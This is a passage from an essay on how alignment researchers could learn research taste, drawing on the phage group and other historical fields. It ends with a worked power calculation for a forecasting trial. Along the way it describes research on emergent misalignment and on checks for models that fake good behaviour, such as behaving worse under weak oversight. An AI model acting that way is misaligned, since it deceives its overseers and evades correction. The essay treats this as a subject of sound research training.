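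Another difficulty is that AI models quickly become outdated. Laboratories still use the T phages, but Clymer wrote less than a year after his project began that much better open models had since appeared. Researchers who change the shared system every year lose the long record that makes results comparable, but if they keep it for ten years, they will become experts on a model that no longer resembles anything people use.

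Nobody appears to have proposed a formal equivalent of the phage treaty for alignment, and the comparison is only an inference from history. It suggests that researchers could agree on a few open models and a few dozen model organisms made with different recipes, set a date for replacing them, and expect every trainee to check at least one finding on something outside the list. Biologists do something similar when they standardise an animal first and reintroduce variation later, for example by exposing laboratory mice to ordinary microbes. The phage group eventually got its outside check by exchanging researchers with another laboratory. Élie Wollman came to Caltech from Lwoff's department in Paris, and according to the National Academies Press, many of the Americans then went to work there for a time.

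### Repeating key experiments

A newcomer who repeats a well-known experiment learns which steps nearly fail, which published papers rarely mention. The Cold Spring Harbor course could teach this because phage was cheap, results came overnight, and the instructors could recognize a spoiled plate.

Some alignment experiments would suit such a course. In one, researchers trained a model only to write bad code and found that it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that the most affected of the original open models misbehaved only 6% of the time. A student who read 20 of that model's answers would have a 29% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29), and might wrongly conclude that the experiment had failed. Later models, trained on bad medical or financial advice, show the effect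 more strongly and would make a better first exercise.

The student would then have to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Researchers usually have another language model score the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a small one-person audit of a single model organism, concludes that this is a good way to discover effects but not yet a reproducible way to measure them. Researchers using the T phages didn't have this problem, because two people looking at the same plate would count about the same number of holes.

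ARENA's five-week course comes closest to this practice, and Clymer's project went further by having three trainees build the test system themselves. They came up with about eight checks for whether a model is faking good behaviour. One was whether the model behaves worse when oversight is weak, and another was whether the test clears a model that is surely not faking. Clymer thought they would have worked much faster if they had known these checks at the start, so a course could save the next group that time by teaching them.

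A course in alignment is more likely to teach mistakes than the phage course was, because the field has few experiments that every school accepts. A course designed in 2022 would probably have included the car neuron, which Cammarata now thinks everyone misread. The organisers could reduce this risk by including an experiment from a rival school and a famous result that has not held up. This suggestion is an inference from the earlier fields, and ARENA may have good reasons to spend its five weeks on skills. AI agents can repeat many of these experiments in an afternoon, so students would learn little unless they had to predict the results and explain the failures themselves.

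### Blunt criticism in small groups

Delbrück's students and Crick's colleagues learned from hearing why an idea was wrong soon after someone proposed it. This depended on being able to check the objections. The Macy group argued just as bluntly but had no experiment that could settle its disagreements.

Alignment researchers already criticise one another in public, and sharing models makes their arguments more specific. Arcadia's post claimed that released model organisms follow instructions less well than the models they came from, have less coherent preferences, and sometimes fail to reason properly. AuditBench's first author, Abhay Sheshadri, replied that his team had deliberately trained those models without reasoning and had hardly used them. Another reader thought most of the evidence was weak. He argued that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions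 less often, and that such changes matter for testing auditing tools but not for studying extreme characters. A newcomer would have learned more about when damage to a model matters from the whole exchange than from the post or the replies alone.

An online thread can't quite replace a small meeting. People usually post finished work, strangers join in for a day or two, and a beginner with a half-formed idea may not want to be wrong in public. A group of ten who met weekly could discuss ideas nobody had tried yet. But members who work at competing companies couldn't always describe their unfinished results, and a group that always agreed would also pass on its shared biases faster. AFFINE has tried the whiteboard half of this practice, though its organisers put more weight on independence than on bluntness. The Ratio Club's ban on professors suggests that mentors who write the students' references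 should stay away from such groups, though no alignment programme seems to have tested this rule.

### People from other fields

Outsiders can bring solutions that the field doesn't know about, and they have less reason to defend its habits. PIBBSS recruits them for this purpose. The comparison between AuditBench and diseased mice shows what they can contribute, because biologists have spent decades learning how a sick mouse can mislead them. But the comparison probably came a little late, because researchers had already found the readable traces without it in October 2025.

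Analogies from other fields also need checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a neural network can be a model organism at all. A mouse can stand in for a human partly because the two share ancestors, and a network shares none with either. Hardalupas (2021), cited in the encyclopedia, compares networks to animals that biologists choose for one convenient feature, such as the squid with its giant nerve fibre. This objection applies to using networks to study animals. Using one language model to study another is safer because companies train them in broadly similar ways, but it becomes riskier as training methods diverge.

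The phage group made outsiders take the same course and work on the same organisms, while the Macy conferences let participants keep their own subjects and argue about words. This contrast suggests that economists or neuroscientists who join alignment should spend a few weeks on the shared models before looking for a problem that their old fields could help with. This is an inference from two cases, and the standard exercises might also teach outsiders to think like everyone else, which would defeat the purpose of inviting them.

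### Time and freedom to choose

Long-term funding lets people attempt problems whose value won't be clear for years and recover from a bad choice. Sergey Gorbunov, whom Olah quotes in *Research Taste Exercises*, tells graduate students not to listen to their advisers, because graduate school is the only time they can fail as often as they need to. Perutz had more than twenty years to work on haemoglobin, and the MRC could wait because nothing terrible would happen if he was slow.

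Alignment meets this condition badly. Even with its longest extension, a MATS fellowship lasts about 15 months. If there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives before a five-year project is finished, the project has to be worth about twice as much as one that would certainly be done in time. Some projects are worth that much, so it makes sense to fund a few people for five years, but this is harder to justify for most newcomers. Anyone funded for that long would also need permission to change tools along the way, since the models they started with would soon be out of date.

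Freedom without feedback did not teach taste. Agre had five years of support and spent several of them unable to find a topic. Funders can also narrow researchers' choices without meaning to. The US National Institutes of Health gave official status to a list of model organisms in 2000, and an internal study in 2016 found that projects using them won grants more often than applications as a whole. Projects using these organisms may have been better, but a young biologist would still have noticed which organisms were easier to fund. Students would probably notice the same thing if alignment funders adopted an official set of models.

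### Writing down what went wrong

Written self-criticism shows newcomers the choices that published successes leave out. McDermott and the students who wrote the MIT guide were free to be honest, but this is harder for someone whose next grant depends on the project.

Alignment researchers are unusually good at criticising their own work. Clymer wrote that his results were not very informative and explained why, noting that the models' apparent deception often didn't carry over from one situation to another. Shimi did the same for Refine. But Clymer also came away more optimistic about the method, and a reader can't tell from his account alone whether that was good judgment or attachment to a year's work. Insiders tend to criticise how they carried out a project more readily than they question whether anyone should have done it, and Agre needed years and exposure to a different field to see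 that second problem.

Researchers could make these accounts more honest by writing part of them in advance. Preetum Nakkiran, also quoted by Olah, recommends that anyone about to spend more than a month on something first write a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what they expect to find. A researcher who published that document with the results would show students where those expectations were wrong. Nakkiran suggested writing it as an exercise in thinking about goals, and publishing it is a small extension of his idea.

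### How to test one of these practices

The lottery trial suggested for Michael Fischbach's course would also suit a short course of repeated experiments. Applicants who took the course and those still waiting for a place would consider many pairs of unpublished experiments and forecast which one in each pair will succeed. The organisers would have to write down beforehand what counts as success.

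Suppose that people without the course are right 50% of the time, as the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues roughly were, and that the course raises this to 60%. The number of independent forecasts each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for calling a difference real, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The terms in square brackets measure how much single forecasts vary by luck. Putting in 0.6 and 0.5 gives

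n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

Halving the difference in accuracy roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it. If the course only raised accuracy from 55% to 60%, each group would need about 1,530 forecasts.

The formula assumes that each forecast is a separate piece of evidence, but 20 forecasts by one person are not. If the lottery happens to put two unusually good forecasters in one group, all 40 of their answers will push that group's score up, and the course will get the credit. When each person makes m forecasts, the required number grows by a factor of

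1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two forecasts by the same person. If people's true accuracy varies by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), ρ is about 0.01, and each group needs about 460 forecasts at 20 per person. If it varies by 11 points, ρ is about 0.05, and the number rises to about 750, or 38 people per group.

Asking the same people for more forecasts soon stops helping. With ρ at 0.05, one person's forecasts can never be worth more than 1/ρ = 20 independent ones, so each group would need at least 20 people even if they forecast all year. The same problem arises if everyone judges the same few pairs, so the organisers should draw each person's 20 pairs from a pool of perhaps 200. People who take the course together also share an instructor, so one run can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the instructor.

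This is feasible. Wen and colleagues' experts took nine minutes per pair, so 20 forecasts would take three hours. ARENA had 29 students in early 2026, so three intakes of that size would supply the 76 people needed if ρ is 0.05. The hardest part would be finding 200 pairs of unpublished experiments, since Wen and colleagues had only 33. A programme the size of MATS, which has 120 fellows, could ask each fellow for two pairs, provided that nobody forecast a friend's project.

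Even a good result would not cover the choice of problem. Suppose one experiment has a 90% chance of succeeding and would be worth 1 point, while another has a 20% chance and would be worth 10. A good forecaster knows that the first is more likely to succeed, but the second is worth more than twice as much on average (2 points against 0.9). Someone used to being rewarded for correct forecasts might start choosing experiments like the first.

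Forecasters often fail to predict the most valuable results. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment surveyed experts before publishing, and the experts found the result highly unexpected. An excellent forecaster would probably have bet against this result, and one who also chose projects by their chance of success would never have run the experiment.

The organisers could add a second task to the trial, in which trainees spend an imaginary budget on a list of possible experiments and explain their choices. The organisers could check whether the explanations follow Boaz Barak's advice in *Research Taste Exercises* to choose problems that isolate the main obstacle, even if solving them doesn't sound impressive. Judges from several rival schools could score the choices without knowing who had taken the course, and again three years later, when they would know how some of the experiments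 had turned out.
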